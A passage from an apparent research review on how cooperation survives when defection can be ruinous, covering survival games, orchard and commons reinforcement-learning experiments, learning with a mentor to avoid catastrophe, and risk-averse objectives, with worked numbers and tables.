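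Repetition over time raises the same problem. An agent that always responds to a given situation in the same way will mishandle it either every time or never, so if all 100 rounds look alike, the risk is concentrated in the first. A long record without defection is then excellent evidence of how the agent handles familiar situations, but almost no evidence of how it would handle a new one.

### Games in which the payoff is survival

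So far the players have had no decisions to make. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Three-Gambler Ruin Game*, Kehagias, Gkyzis and colleagues (2024) note that traditional work on gambler's ruin leaves out strategy, and they add it by letting each gambler choose whom to bet against. For studying cooperation, it is more useful to let the players' behaviour determine the odds of survival.

The idea goes back to Eshel and Weinshall's *Cooperation in a repeated game with random payment function* (1988). In their model, the rules change at random from one encounter to the next, and the result of one encounter affects a player's ability to take part in the next. They showed that, under plausible assumptions, every equilibrium of the whole sequence involves cooperating in some encounters that would be prisoner's dilemmas if played alone, since a partner who dies in one encounter can't help in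 later ones.

Salagnac and Wakeley (2021), in *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, study a version with fixed rules. Two players face *n* dangerous steps, such as cold nights or attacks by a predator, and the only payoff is being alive at the end. Five probabilities describe a player's chance of getting through one step:

| The player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner is dead |
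|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | *a* | *b* | *a*₀ |
| Defects | *c* | *d* | *a*₀ |

A step is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. The model also requires *a*² > *bc*, so that two cooperators are more likely to both survive a step than a cooperator and a defector are. In the main example, *a* is 0.97, *b* is 0.94, *c* is 0.99 and *d* is 0.95. Each value is 0.94 plus a hundredth of the corresponding payoff in the familiar prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 5 and 1). Defecting against a cooperator therefore cuts the defector's own risk of dying from 3% to 1% and raises the partner's from 3% to 6%.

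A player is always in one of three states: alive with a partner, alive alone, or dead. If both partners cooperate, a player in the first state stays there with probability *a*², or 0.941, ends up alone with probability *a*(1 − *a*), or 0.029, and dies with probability 0.03. A lone player survives each step with probability *a*₀. A player who loses a partner never gets another, and death is permanent. This is a three-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one and, here, on the two players' current actions.

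Defection is less dangerous here than in the one-strike game. A single defection can kill the partner but usually doesn't, and the defector suffers only later, by having to go on alone. *Survivor's dilemma*, which analyses a similar game in a volatile environment, describes this as indirect punishment, because the cheated partner's early death leaves the free-rider vulnerable.

### How length changes the game

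The simplest players to put into such a game are ones who always cooperate or always defect. Wakeley and Nowak (2019), in *A two-player iterated survival game*, asked which type would spread in a population if survival were the only source of advantage. In one of their examples the step probabilities are harsh: 0.8 for a cooperator with a cooperator, 0.9 for a defector with a cooperator, 0.6 for a cooperator with a defector, 0.7 for two defectors, and only 0.3 for anyone alone. Their formulas give these chances of surviving the whole game:

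| Steps | Cooperator with cooperator | Defector with cooperator | Cooperator with defector | Defector with defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 19.0% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 1.70% | 0.53% | 0.26% | 0.17% |

In a one-step game, defecting is better whether the partner cooperates or defects. With three steps, it is better to match the partner, which makes the game a stag hunt. From five steps on, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, even though defecting would still improve a player's odds in any single step. Wakeley and Nowak call this a harmony game because the dilemma has disappeared.

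Their general condition is that two cooperators must be more likely to both survive a step than any other pair, and more likely than a loner is to survive it alone. If this holds, cooperation spreads in a large population once the game is long enough. When loners do better than pairs, a longer game can have the opposite effect. In another of their examples, cooperating is the better choice against either type of partner in a single step, but loners survive each step with probability 0.9, which is higher than for any player in a pair. As the game gets longer, it becomes a stag hunt and then a prisoner's dilemma.

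In a similar earlier predator model by Garay, which Wakeley and Nowak summarise, players who help their partner can't establish themselves in a selfish population that faces one attack, but in some cases they can when it faces eight.

Selection depends only on relative success, so it can favour cooperation even when most cooperators die. In the ten-step game above, more than 98% of the players in fully cooperative pairs die, but they still do better than the others.

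### When to start defecting

Players who can change their behaviour are tempted to cooperate for most of the game and defect near the end. In Salagnac and Wakeley's model, each strategy is defined by a number *i*, and the player cooperates until the last *i* steps, then defects. A 50-step game therefore has 51 strategies, from cooperating throughout to defecting throughout, and the players commit to one before they start.

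Suppose the partner will cooperate to the end. With the example's probabilities and 50 steps, a player's chances of survival are:

| Final defections | Lone-survivor probability 0.8 | Lone-survivor probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 37.8% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 38.5% |
| 50 | 4.0% | 60.5% |

If a lone player survives each step with probability 0.8, a player does best by defecting in the last six steps. If that probability is 0.99, defecting from the start is best. A defector then survives each step with probability 0.99 whether or not the partner is alive, so the partner's death does not lower the defector's odds. The partner's chance of surviving the game drops from 37.8% to about 12%.

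Defecting is optimal only in the last six steps because it makes the current step safer but risks losing the partner for later ones. In the last step there is no later loss to weigh, so defecting is better, with a 99% chance of survival against 97% for cooperating. Losing the partner matters more when more steps remain. A player who defects throughout the last six steps has an 83% chance of surviving them when starting with a cooperating partner, and 26% when starting alone. With seven steps to go, the risk of losing the partner slightly outweighs the benefit of a safer step. Cooperating once and then defecting six times gives a 78.45% chance of survival, against 78.39% for defecting in all seven.

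This calculation doesn't depend on how many steps came before, so the optimum is six whether the game has 50 steps or 5,000. A longer game makes it less likely that both players reach the closing phase, but it doesn't change what they should do if they get there. If the partner dies earlier, the planned switching point no longer matters.

Salagnac and Wakeley derive the value of *a*₀ at which this limit on defection disappears, which is about 0.951 with the example's numbers. Below this cutoff, there is a best number of final defections against a fully cooperative partner, however long the game is. Above it, each additional defection eventually helps the player, who therefore does best to defect from the beginning if the game is long enough. The cutoff always lies between *a*², the chance that both members of a cooperating pair survive a step, and *a*, the chance that a given member survives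 it.

In the ordinary finite prisoner's dilemma, the backward-induction argument for defection extends from the last round to the first. Here it extends back only a few steps. The reason resembles the condition for cooperation in the finite fatal game, where the payoff from mutual defection had to be high enough that players wanted to survive to receive it. In the low-survival example, even a defecting partner is worth keeping alive, because two defectors each survive a step with probability 0.95, while a player alone survives with probability 0.8.

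Assuming that a partner will cooperate to the end is optimistic, though. When both players choose how many times to defect at the end, no number is a best reply to itself in the example with *a*₀ at 0.8, so neither player can settle on a number and expect the other to match it. In a 20-step game with *a*₀ at 0.86, players who keep adjusting to each other end up alternating between 4 and 11 final defections.

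The outcome is sensitive to small changes in *b* and *c*. If each is lower by 0.01, the same 20-step game has twelve equilibria, one for every number of final defections from 4 to 15. A pair that starts by cooperating settles at 4, and each player has about a 36% chance of survival. A pair that starts by defecting in every step settles at 15, and each player's chance is about 26%. Both players would do better if they reduced their defections together, but neither gains by doing so alone.

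Salagnac and Wakeley tested how typical these examples are by drawing a million random sets of probabilities and discarding those that broke their conditions. When they drew from the whole range between 0 and 1, additional defection was always favoured in about 67% of the remaining cases. When they restricted the draws to games in which pairs were fairly safe at each step and loners could be worse off, the figure fell to 23%. Where additional defection was not always favoured, it usually stopped being favoured after a small number of final defections, with a median of 2.4 in the restricted sample.

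The model also doesn't let players retaliate against a defector or walk away, as most learners would be able to do. When loners survive well, a player who follows the advice to defect early is in effect hoping that the partner dies soon, and might prefer to leave if that were possible.

### A population that lives on its winnings

In survival games, cooperation affects the odds of death directly. In the demographic prisoner's dilemma, which Joshua Epstein introduced in 1998, it affects them through players' wealth, as in gambler's ruin. Gibaud (2019), in *Dynamical Prisoner's Dilemma*, turned Epstein's simulation into a model precise enough for proofs.

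In the model, players wander at random over a square grid whose opposite edges join. Each player either always cooperates or always defects. When two players on the same square play each other, each gains *R* if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, the defector gains *T*, which is more than *R*, and the cooperator loses *S*. If both defect, a coin toss decides which of them loses 2*P* and which loses nothing. A player whose wealth falls to zero dies. A player whose wealth passes a threshold can have a child if the grid has room. The child inherits the parent's strategy, and its starting wealth is deducted from the parent's.

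Gibaud proved two theorems about the long run:

- If *S* is large enough compared with *R*, then from any start with at least one living defector, all the cooperators eventually die, with probability 1.
- If *R* is large enough compared with *S* plus a child's starting wealth, and *T* is large enough compared with 2*P* plus that same wealth, then from any start with at least two cooperators and one defector there is a positive probability that none of the original players ever dies.

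"Large enough" depends on the size of the grid, its capacity, and how fast players move, play and breed, and the theorems give no numerical threshold. They show that the bad result is certain but only that the good one is possible, and its probability could be small.

The defectors in the first theorem also fare badly. Once the cooperators are dead, no game creates wealth, and every game between defectors destroys some. Since a game can kill only one of its two players, the rules imply that the population shrinks to a single defector.

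Neither theorem covers the wide band of payoffs that lies between them. Gibaud simulated this band on a seven-by-seven grid, starting with ten cooperators and ten defectors and running each combination of *R* and *S* 100 times. He also analysed a simplified model without space or births, in which a cooperator always has the same chance of meeting another cooperator. There, a cooperator has a positive chance of never going broke if its average winnings are positive, that is, if the share of cooperators times *R* exceeds the share of defectors times *S*. If a cooperator loses three times as much when cheated as it earns from cooperation, cooperators must make up more than three-quarters of the population.

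When *R* and *S* are equal, the simplified model is gambler's ruin again. A cooperator with ten units of wealth, in a population where 55% cooperate, has a 13% chance of losing it all and dying. But in the full model, each cooperator's death makes the survivors more likely to meet a defector next, so their odds worsen.

### Populations and single groups

All this evidence concerns populations in which new individuals replace the dead. In Wakeley and Nowak's model of a finite population, births replace whoever died in the last game. The process can therefore favour cooperation even though no individual learns from ruin.

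Selection can make a population more careful even if no agent learns. For example, 1,000 groups of ten agents might play a game in which one slip by any agent destroys its group. In half the groups each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of slipping each round, and in the other half one in 10,000. After 100 rounds, about 184 of the careless groups and 452 of the careful ones remain, so about 364 groups have been destroyed and the careful share has risen from 50% to 71%. If the survivors then multiply to refill the population and play another 100 rounds, the careful share reaches 86%. Someone who examined only the survivors might easily conclude that they had learned caution from experience.

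A single group has no such process. A careless group has a 63% chance of ruin in its first 100 rounds, and a ruined group has no later rounds in which to behave differently. Taleb and colleagues make the same objection to managing such risks by experience, because preparing for the next disaster after suffering the last one assumes that the last one was survivable. Wakeley and Nowak's results depend on population size in a similar way. If the population consists of one cooperator and one defector with equal chances of survival when alone, the defector is always more likely to survive, however long the game lasts.

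Selection also works only if groups differ and fail at different times. If all 1,000 groups consisted of copies of a single model, there would be no careful variety to take over. If the copies also met the same confusing situation in the same round, they could all be ruined at once, leaving no survivors to refill the population.

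## Reinforcement learners with and without resets

A reinforcement learner can change its behavior after a bad result, which the players in evolutionary models can't. But a learner that has just been ruined needs another game to apply what it learned, and ordinary training provides that game through a reset.

### How a learner finds out about ruin

Suppose a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.9 plays the one-strike game from the opening table, and its partner always cooperates. It has defected often enough to learn that defecting is worth 5. It has never cooperated, and its estimate for cooperating is 0, so it defects whenever it isn't exploring. Each defection ruins the game, and a reset starts a new one.

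Eventually the learner cooperates while exploring. It gets 3 and, for the first time, reaches a second live round. Its highest-valued action there is to defect for 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so it updates its estimate of the value of cooperating towards 7.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, from 0 to 0.75. After eleven such experiences the estimate exceeds 5, and cooperating becomes the higher-valued action. The estimate keeps rising towards 30 because the next live round is now worth more too.

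A learner that acts at random one time in ten cooperates by chance about once in twenty moves, so it needs about 220 moves to gather those eleven experiences. In about 209 of them it defects and ruins a game. As in equilibrium theory, the learner needs a discount factor above 0.4, since only then does 3 plus a discounted 5 beat 5. But it also has to ruin those games to discover the rules, which players in equilibrium theory already know.

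In many games, ruin comes some time after the act that made it unavoidable. For example, a fishery might collapse ten moves after the harvest that doomed it. A basic Q-learner updates only the value of the move it has just made, using its current estimate for the situation that follows. The first collapse therefore lowers only the value of the last move before it, and the second can lower the value of the move before that. The learner must go through the same collapse about ten times before the value of the harvest falls, and with a discount factor of 0.9, the loss has by then shrunk to about a third of its size. Each update also uses the value of the best action available next, so the loss spreads back only through situations that offer no escape, and correctly stops at the last move that could have prevented the collapse.

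### An orchard that refills

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies delayed ruin of this kind. Agents move around a map collecting apples. New apples grow faster when more remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps, when the whole orchard returns. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Each agent learns independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values in Q-learning.

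An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. When agents learned in groups, the apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes, because agents that move more or less at random are bad at finding them, and the total harvest was close to the best it would ever be. As the agents became skilled, from about episode 900, they emptied the orchard in every episode, in some cases by the halfway point. At the worst stage they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. Recovery began around episode 1,500.

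The groups spent about 600 episodes getting worse or doing badly. A ruined orchard stayed ruined for the rest of the episode, but the next episode began with a full one, so the learners suffered no lasting harm. The early period is also a reason not to carry results from one kind of game to another, because clumsy random behaviour was harmless in the orchard but is about the worst thing an agent can do in the one-strike game.

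The apple stock recovered mainly because agents shot their rivals, rather than because they showed restraint. Agents first learned to shoot rivals to stop them taking scarce apples, then began shooting when apples were less scarce. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the stock survived. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the shooting beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. This hardly seems like cooperation. If a hit removed its victim permanently, the same behaviour would preserve the apples by eliminating the other agents.

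Better learning wouldn't necessarily have led the group to show restraint. An agent that leaves an apple as seed gets the whole benefit if it is alone. If twelve agents share the harvest equally, it gets about a twelfth, and if a neighbour eats the apple first, it gets nothing. An agent that accurately estimates its own return can therefore still choose to grab the apple. In another experiment, only one agent in twelve had the beam. It took over a territory, kept the others out, harvested sustainably and collected more apples than they did.

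Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use of a commons. Their results support this only for a commons that is repeatedly refilled, because the harvest did not start to recover until after about 1,500 refills.

### How patience and severity change the game

The orchard is too complicated to solve analytically. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to an environment with a prosperous state and a degraded one. *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024) works through the two-agent version.

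In the prosperous state, each agent chooses every year whether to pay 5 into a common fund, which grows by a fifth and is then split equally. If both pay, each gains 1. If only one pays, the payer loses 2 and the other gains 3. If neither pays, both get 0. Each defector also adds one percentage point to that year's risk of collapse, so if both always defect, collapse takes about 50 years on average. After a collapse, both agents receive a fixed amount each year whatever they do, and the environment has a one in 10,000 chance of recovering each year. Barfuss chose these timescales with climate change in mind.

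Whether to cooperate then depends on how much the agents care about the future and how bad the collapse is. Barfuss's equations give these thresholds:

| Yearly payoff after collapse | Greed disappears above a discount factor of | Fear disappears above a discount factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | never |
| −2 | 0.985 | never |
| −5 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| −10 | 0.945 | 0.969 |

Below both thresholds, the game is a tragedy of the commons, in which defecting is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Between them, it is a stag hunt. Above both, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does, which Barfuss calls a comedy. Reaching either threshold takes considerable patience, since a payoff a century away counts for about 5% of the same payoff today at a yearly discount factor of 0.970, and about 61% at 0.995.

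In the top row, which is the closest to ruin, no amount of patience removes fear. The same is true of the one-strike game, but making ruin worse never removes fear there, whereas a bad enough collapse does in Barfuss's game. This is because cooperating beside a defector in Barfuss's game halves the yearly risk of collapse, so it tends to delay collapse even if the partner never cooperates. In the one-strike game, the partner's defection causes ruin whatever the other player does.

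A lone cooperator achieves less in a larger group because each member controls a smaller share of the risk. The more actors there are, the more severe the collapse has to be before they will cooperate, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's research summary *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020). Barfuss, Donges and colleagues found that, for large groups, the critical severity settles at a fixed amount per actor, regardless of how productive the common fund is. *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, a later paper by Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, adds that tipping points can create incentives that work against conservation.

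### Where the learning equations lead

Incentives are one thing, and where a pair of learners ends up is another. To find out, Barfuss and various colleagues replace the noisy learning algorithm with an equation for its average behaviour. For each action in each state:

new probability = old probability × exp(η*E*) / *Z*

*E* is the temporal-difference error, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected, including the value of the next state. η sets the speed of learning, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If an agent cooperates half the time, and η*E* is 0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, it will cooperate 62% of the time after the update. Because the equation multiplies the current probability, an action whose probability is exactly zero stays at zero.

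In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) applied this to the same kind of game with faster dynamics. Each defector added ten percentage points to the risk of collapse, each agent lost 5 per round while the environment was collapsed, and recovery took 100 rounds on average. They tried 250 random starting points for each discount factor. The learners always ended in full defection when the discount factor was below 0.7 and in full cooperation when it was above 0.85. In between, both outcomes were stable, and the starting point determined which one the pair reached.

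Whether a pair cooperates also depends on its history. When the researchers slowly raised the discount factor during learning, defectors switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, the cooperators kept cooperating until it fell to 0.7. Learning was also very slow near the boundary. Two pairs with almost identical starting points seemed to have settled after about 180 steps and stayed there for more than 200 further steps before moving to very different strategies. Stopping the run during that period would have made the result look stable when it wasn't.

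These equations implicitly assume a reset. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) derives them by letting the agents interact infinitely many times before each change in behaviour, and it explicitly excludes environments with absorbing states. The exclusion is necessary because, if a collapse were permanent, all but a limited number of those interactions would come after it, and what the agents learned about the prosperous state would depend on the few rounds before it. With recovery every 100 rounds, the agents can go through as many collapses as they need to average out chance.

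### Learning to repair the damage

Geng and colleagues derived conditions for learned cooperation in a game whose players can undo the damage themselves. In their two-state donation game, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the partner a benefit, *b*_A in the good state and a smaller *b*_B in the degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation leads back. Two cooperative strategies can be stable for Q-learners. One, which could be called unforgiving, cooperates in the good state and defects in the degraded state. The other repairs the damage by cooperating in both. Their conditions, with δ as the discount factor, are:

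unforgiving: δ > *c*/*b*_A

repairing: δ > *c*/(*b*_A − *b*_B)

Both come from comparing a single defection with its consequences. Against an unforgiving partner, a defector collects *b*_A now and nothing afterwards, whereas a cooperator collects *b*_A − *c* in every round. Against a repairing partner, a defector saves *c* now, spends the next round in the degraded state, and can then return to the good one. The defector loses *b*_A − *b*_B in that single round, so defection is more tempting and the players have to be more patient.

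Over 100 simulation runs by Geng and colleagues, learners consistently learned to repair rather than to use the unforgiving strategy, even though the unforgiving strategy works over a wider range of discount factors. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.33, and Geng and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.999, far above both. All the learners started out preferring to defect. They explored completely at random at first and ended up exploring 1% of the time.

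The reason is exploration. With 1% exploration, one of the two agents defects by accident about once in 100 rounds. An unforgiving pair then stays in the degraded state until both agents cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes about 40,000 rounds, so it spends about 0.25% of its time in the good state. A repairing pair usually recovers in the next round and spends about 99% of its time in the good state.

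If the degraded state is permanent and yields a payoff of zero, a defector in the good state still gets *b*_A once and a cooperator still gets *b*_A − *c* per round, so the condition δ > *c*/*b*_A is unchanged. This is the general threshold from equilibrium theory with the donation game's payoffs substituted in. The repairing strategy no longer works, because cooperating in the degraded state cannot restore the good state.

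Setting *b*_B to 0 in the repair condition also gives *c*/*b*_A, but for a game in which the degraded state yields no payoff and the players can still leave it. This game requires the same patience as the unrecoverable one, but the outcomes differ greatly when the players explore. With 1% exploration, a repairing pair spends 99% of its time in the good state of the recoverable game, while a cooperative pair in the unrecoverable game lasts about 100 rounds and is then ruined.

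While exploration lasts, it also makes cooperation less attractive, because the partner may defect at random. If the partner acts at random with probability ε, the condition in the permanent version becomes δ > *c*/[*b*_A(1 − ε/2)²]. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the threshold rises from 0.2 without exploration to 0.22 when ε is 0.1, and to 0.8 when the partner always acts at random, as it does early in training. A moderately patient learner could therefore correctly conclude that cooperation isn't worthwhile, and have no later chance to reconsider.

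Learned reciprocity also depends on restoring cooperation after a defection. In an ordinary repeated donation game, Geng and colleagues' agents moved from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift, which returns to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. Grim was unstable when the agents were very patient and explored little. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017 for more complicated games, also punishes defection for a period and then returns to cooperation.

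In the one-strike game, neither strategy can punish a defection, because the first one ends the game. If a defection only sometimes ends the game, the punishment may be more dangerous than the original defection. For example, when each round with a defection has a 2% chance of ending the game, ten rounds of punishment have an 18% chance of ending it.

### When exploration spoils what agents learn

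Besides causing accidental defections that do immediate damage, exploration can leave agents less cooperative after it has stopped. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) found this effect with 900 agents on a square grid. Each agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Players received 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The extra gain from defecting on a cooperator equalled the loss from being the victim, and the researchers varied this amount between 0.1 and 0.4.

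All 900 agents used one neural network, trained on their pooled experience. Sharing a network is common because it reduces the computation needed to train large groups. A "temperature" controlled how randomly the agents acted, and it fell steadily during 95,000 steps of training. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at the same low temperature in every run. They repeated each setting with 30 random seeds.

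Cooperation fell steadily as early exploration increased and as the payoffs became harsher. Every run ended at the same temperature, so the decline came from what the agents had learned, not just from continued exploration. With more exploration, the network's values for cooperating and defecting converged until they were nearly equal.

A shrinking gap between an agent's values for cooperating and defecting would be particularly bad in a game with ruin. At the final temperature of 0.1, an agent defects about once in 1,000 moves if it values cooperating 0.69 more than defecting, about once in 100 if the gap is 0.46, and half the time if there is no gap. The first defection would end a one-strike game. Weng and Lee's game has no ruined state, so a neighbourhood that lost cooperation could in principle regain it, and they reported average cooperation.

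Their explanation is that the network has no information about how far training has progressed. A neighbour's defection is mostly noise early in training and is more likely to reflect what the neighbour has learned later on, but the network's input contains only the last move of each agent and its neighbours. Adding both the current temperature and a measure of training progress to the input kept cooperation stable as exploration increased, while adding either one alone helped only in some conditions. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation.

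The evidence on sharing is weaker. When Weng and Lee split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, strong exploration did less relative damage to cooperation, but the groups cooperated so little to begin with that they had to define collapse as falling below 15% cooperation instead of 55%. The effect of the network of neighbours is also unclear. They report in the abstract that random connections eliminate cooperation, but in the detailed results random connections behave almost exactly like the grid. Cooperation instead stays low throughout in small-world networks, which add a few long-range links to local ones.

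Exploring less may not solve the problem, because agents can end up cooperating only out of ignorance. Geng and colleagues describe two identical Q-learners in a one-shot donation game, where defecting always earns a higher reward. If both start with optimistic expectations and explore with a probability below 1 − √(*c*/*b*), or about 29% for a benefit *b* of 2 and a cost *c* of 1, they can settle into cooperating most of the time. They cooperate because they haven't tried defecting enough to value it correctly. With little exploration their cooperation rate approaches 100%, so they would do very well on a test of their behaviour.

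In a game with ruin, not knowing what the fatal action does might be useful, since an agent that never tries it survives. But nothing the agent has learned would stop it from trying the action if a new situation or partner led it to experiment.

### Learning with only one life

None of these agents faces permanent ruin. Perolat and colleagues refill the orchard, the environments in Barfuss, Flack and colleagues' paper recover by themselves, Geng and colleagues' players can repair the damage, and Weng and Lee's can't be ruined. Without a way to recover, a learner faces a problem that a better algorithm alone can't solve.

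A learner might face either of two versions of the one-strike game. In one, defection is fatal. In the other, it is harmless, and the partner keeps cooperating whatever happens. As long as the learner cooperates, it gets 3 points a round and sees the same thing in both versions. It can find out which version it is in only by defecting, and in the fatal version it cannot recover afterwards. A learner that tries every action will therefore be ruined in the fatal version, while one that is certain to avoid ruin can never defect and so gives up 2 points a round forever in the harmless version.

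A learner that maximises expected reward will often take the gamble. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating for ever is worth 30. Defecting once to see what happens is worth 5 if it proves fatal, and 50 if it proves harmless, because the learner can then go on defecting. The two plans are equal when the chance that defection is fatal is 44%. So a learner that puts this chance at 40% should, by its own lights, defect in the first round. (A risk-averse learner would want better odds.)

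*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts from the same difficulty. For an agent that learns only by trying actions, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". Most theory of learning during operation avoids the problem by assuming that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent gets regular resets. Without outside help, some algorithms can respect safety limits that they don't know in advance, but the two that the paper singles out need an agent that already has a safe policy, can observe the safety costs and still gets periodic resets.

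An agent can make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, and for a well-understood game that may be enough. The commons learners, for example, could stop exploring after training and use what they had learned in an orchard that never refills. Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations its training didn't include, and a new partner is an obvious example.

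The usual standard of success is also wrong for these cases. Theorists measure an online learner by its regret, the gap between its results and those of a good comparison policy, and are normally satisfied if average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million meets that standard because its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, even if any one of those mistakes could be fatal.

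### What a mentor can and can't prevent

Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor for help. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor to show what they would do. The payoff, which the agent never sees, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its chance of never causing a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and the aim is for total regret, rather than average regret, to approach zero.

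The agent's questions are useful only if the mentor's answers carry over to other rounds. They do under the model's assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety of at most a constant times the distance between the two. All live rounds are alike in the one-strike game, so one question is enough. The mentor cooperates, and the agent copies this in every later round without learning what defection does.

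Even with this assumption, the agent has to keep asking for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated and the share of rounds in which an agent asks shrinks toward zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for learning from a mentor whose policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could master. Its total regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner before it works out the rule, but a weaker condition is enough if the situations contain some randomness. With a mentor available, policies that are learnable without the threat of catastrophe are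 therefore also learnable under it.

The agent is only as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so does an agent with zero regret. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which is easy to arrange in a turn-based game but harder in a fast one.

The theory covers a single agent, and its guarantee does not protect that agent from a second player's defection. If the partner in the one-strike game defects, the game ends whether the agent cooperates, defects or asks the mentor. The mentor would have been ruined too, so the agent has zero regret, which is perfect performance by the theory's standard.

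A partner who changes can also make old advice dangerous. This doesn't matter in the one-strike game, because cooperating never adds to the risk of ruin, but it could matter in games where one player can eliminate the other. A mentor's advice to hold fire near a peaceful rival may be fatal if it is later applied to a rival who looks the same but has since learned to shoot. The model allows payoffs to change from round to round only if the mentor's action stays nearly as safe in similar situations, and a partner who is still learning can break that condition without looking any different.

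## Whether risk-averse learning protects cooperation

A learner that maximises its average reward will accept a chance of ruin if the possible gain is large enough. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) tests learners on a betting game in which the player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 probability of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but leaves the player with nothing 74% of the time. A risk-averse objective gives bad outcomes more weight than the average does, so it can discourage a fatal defection, but it can also destroy cooperation when cooperating is the more dangerous choice.

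### Two ways to weigh bad outcomes

Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. At the 5% level, with 1,000 equally likely outcomes, it is the average of the lowest 50. The usual training method runs a batch of episodes, keeps only the worst 5%, and adjusts the policy to raise their average return.

Mead and colleagues point out that training only on the worst episodes wastes most of the data and prevents the learner from learning from its successes. It can also leave the learner with no learning signal, because the method learns from differences in return among the episodes it keeps. If two agents start the one-strike game by choosing at random, each cooperates with a defector in the first round of a quarter of its games and ends up with 0. The worst 5% of its games then all return 0. Mead and colleagues instead keep every episode and count any return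 above a cap as equal to the cap. They also set a minimum for the cap, which makes the learning signal less likely to vanish.

Entropic value at risk starts from the real probabilities and lets an imaginary adversary shift them towards the bad outcomes, up to a limit. The measure is the lowest average the adversary can reach. At level α, the limit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) of ln(1/α). Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, give an equivalent formula, in which *X* is the total reward and E is the average:

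entropic value at risk = the largest value, over all β > 0, of −(1/β) ln E[e^(−β*X*)] + (1/β) ln α

The exponential makes low rewards dominate the average. Su and colleagues' algorithm finds the best policy for each of several values of β, then keeps the policy with the highest score.

One test of risk-averse learning used a version of gambler's ruin in which the gambler chooses how much to bet, wins with probability 0.68, and can quit at any time. With the risk level set to 0.2 (lower is more cautious), the gambler always quits at once. At 0.4, the gambler bets one unit at a time and quits when only one is left, so never goes broke. At 0.9, the gambler makes larger bets and is more likely both to reach the target and to lose everything. Caution works here because the gambler alone controls how much is at risk.

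Su and colleagues also show that, for a risk-averse learner, it matters whether the discount factor represents impatience or the chance of another round, because only the second makes the learner's total reward uncertain.

Risk aversion can undo cooperation in the one-strike game even with a perfectly reliable partner. If a discount factor of 0.9 represents impatience, cooperating is worth 30 for certain and defecting 5, so a risk-averse learner still cooperates. If 0.9 is instead the probability of another round, one game in ten ends after the first round. A cooperator's worst 5% of games are all among these, and it earns 3 in each, where a defector would earn 5. A learner that maximises the average of its worst 5% of games therefore defects in the first round.

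### Which choice carries the danger

Suppose first that defecting pays 5 but brings a loss of 100 with probability 1%, while cooperating pays a certain 3. Then suppose that two players are in a stag hunt. Cooperating pays 4 if the partner cooperates too, which happens 97% of the time, and 0 otherwise, while defecting pays a certain 3. The measures compare as follows:

| | Average | Average of the worst 5% | Entropic value at risk at 5% |
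|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous defection: defect | 3.95 | −16 | −76 |
| Dangerous defection: cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 3.88 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Stag hunt: defect | 3 | 3 | 3 |

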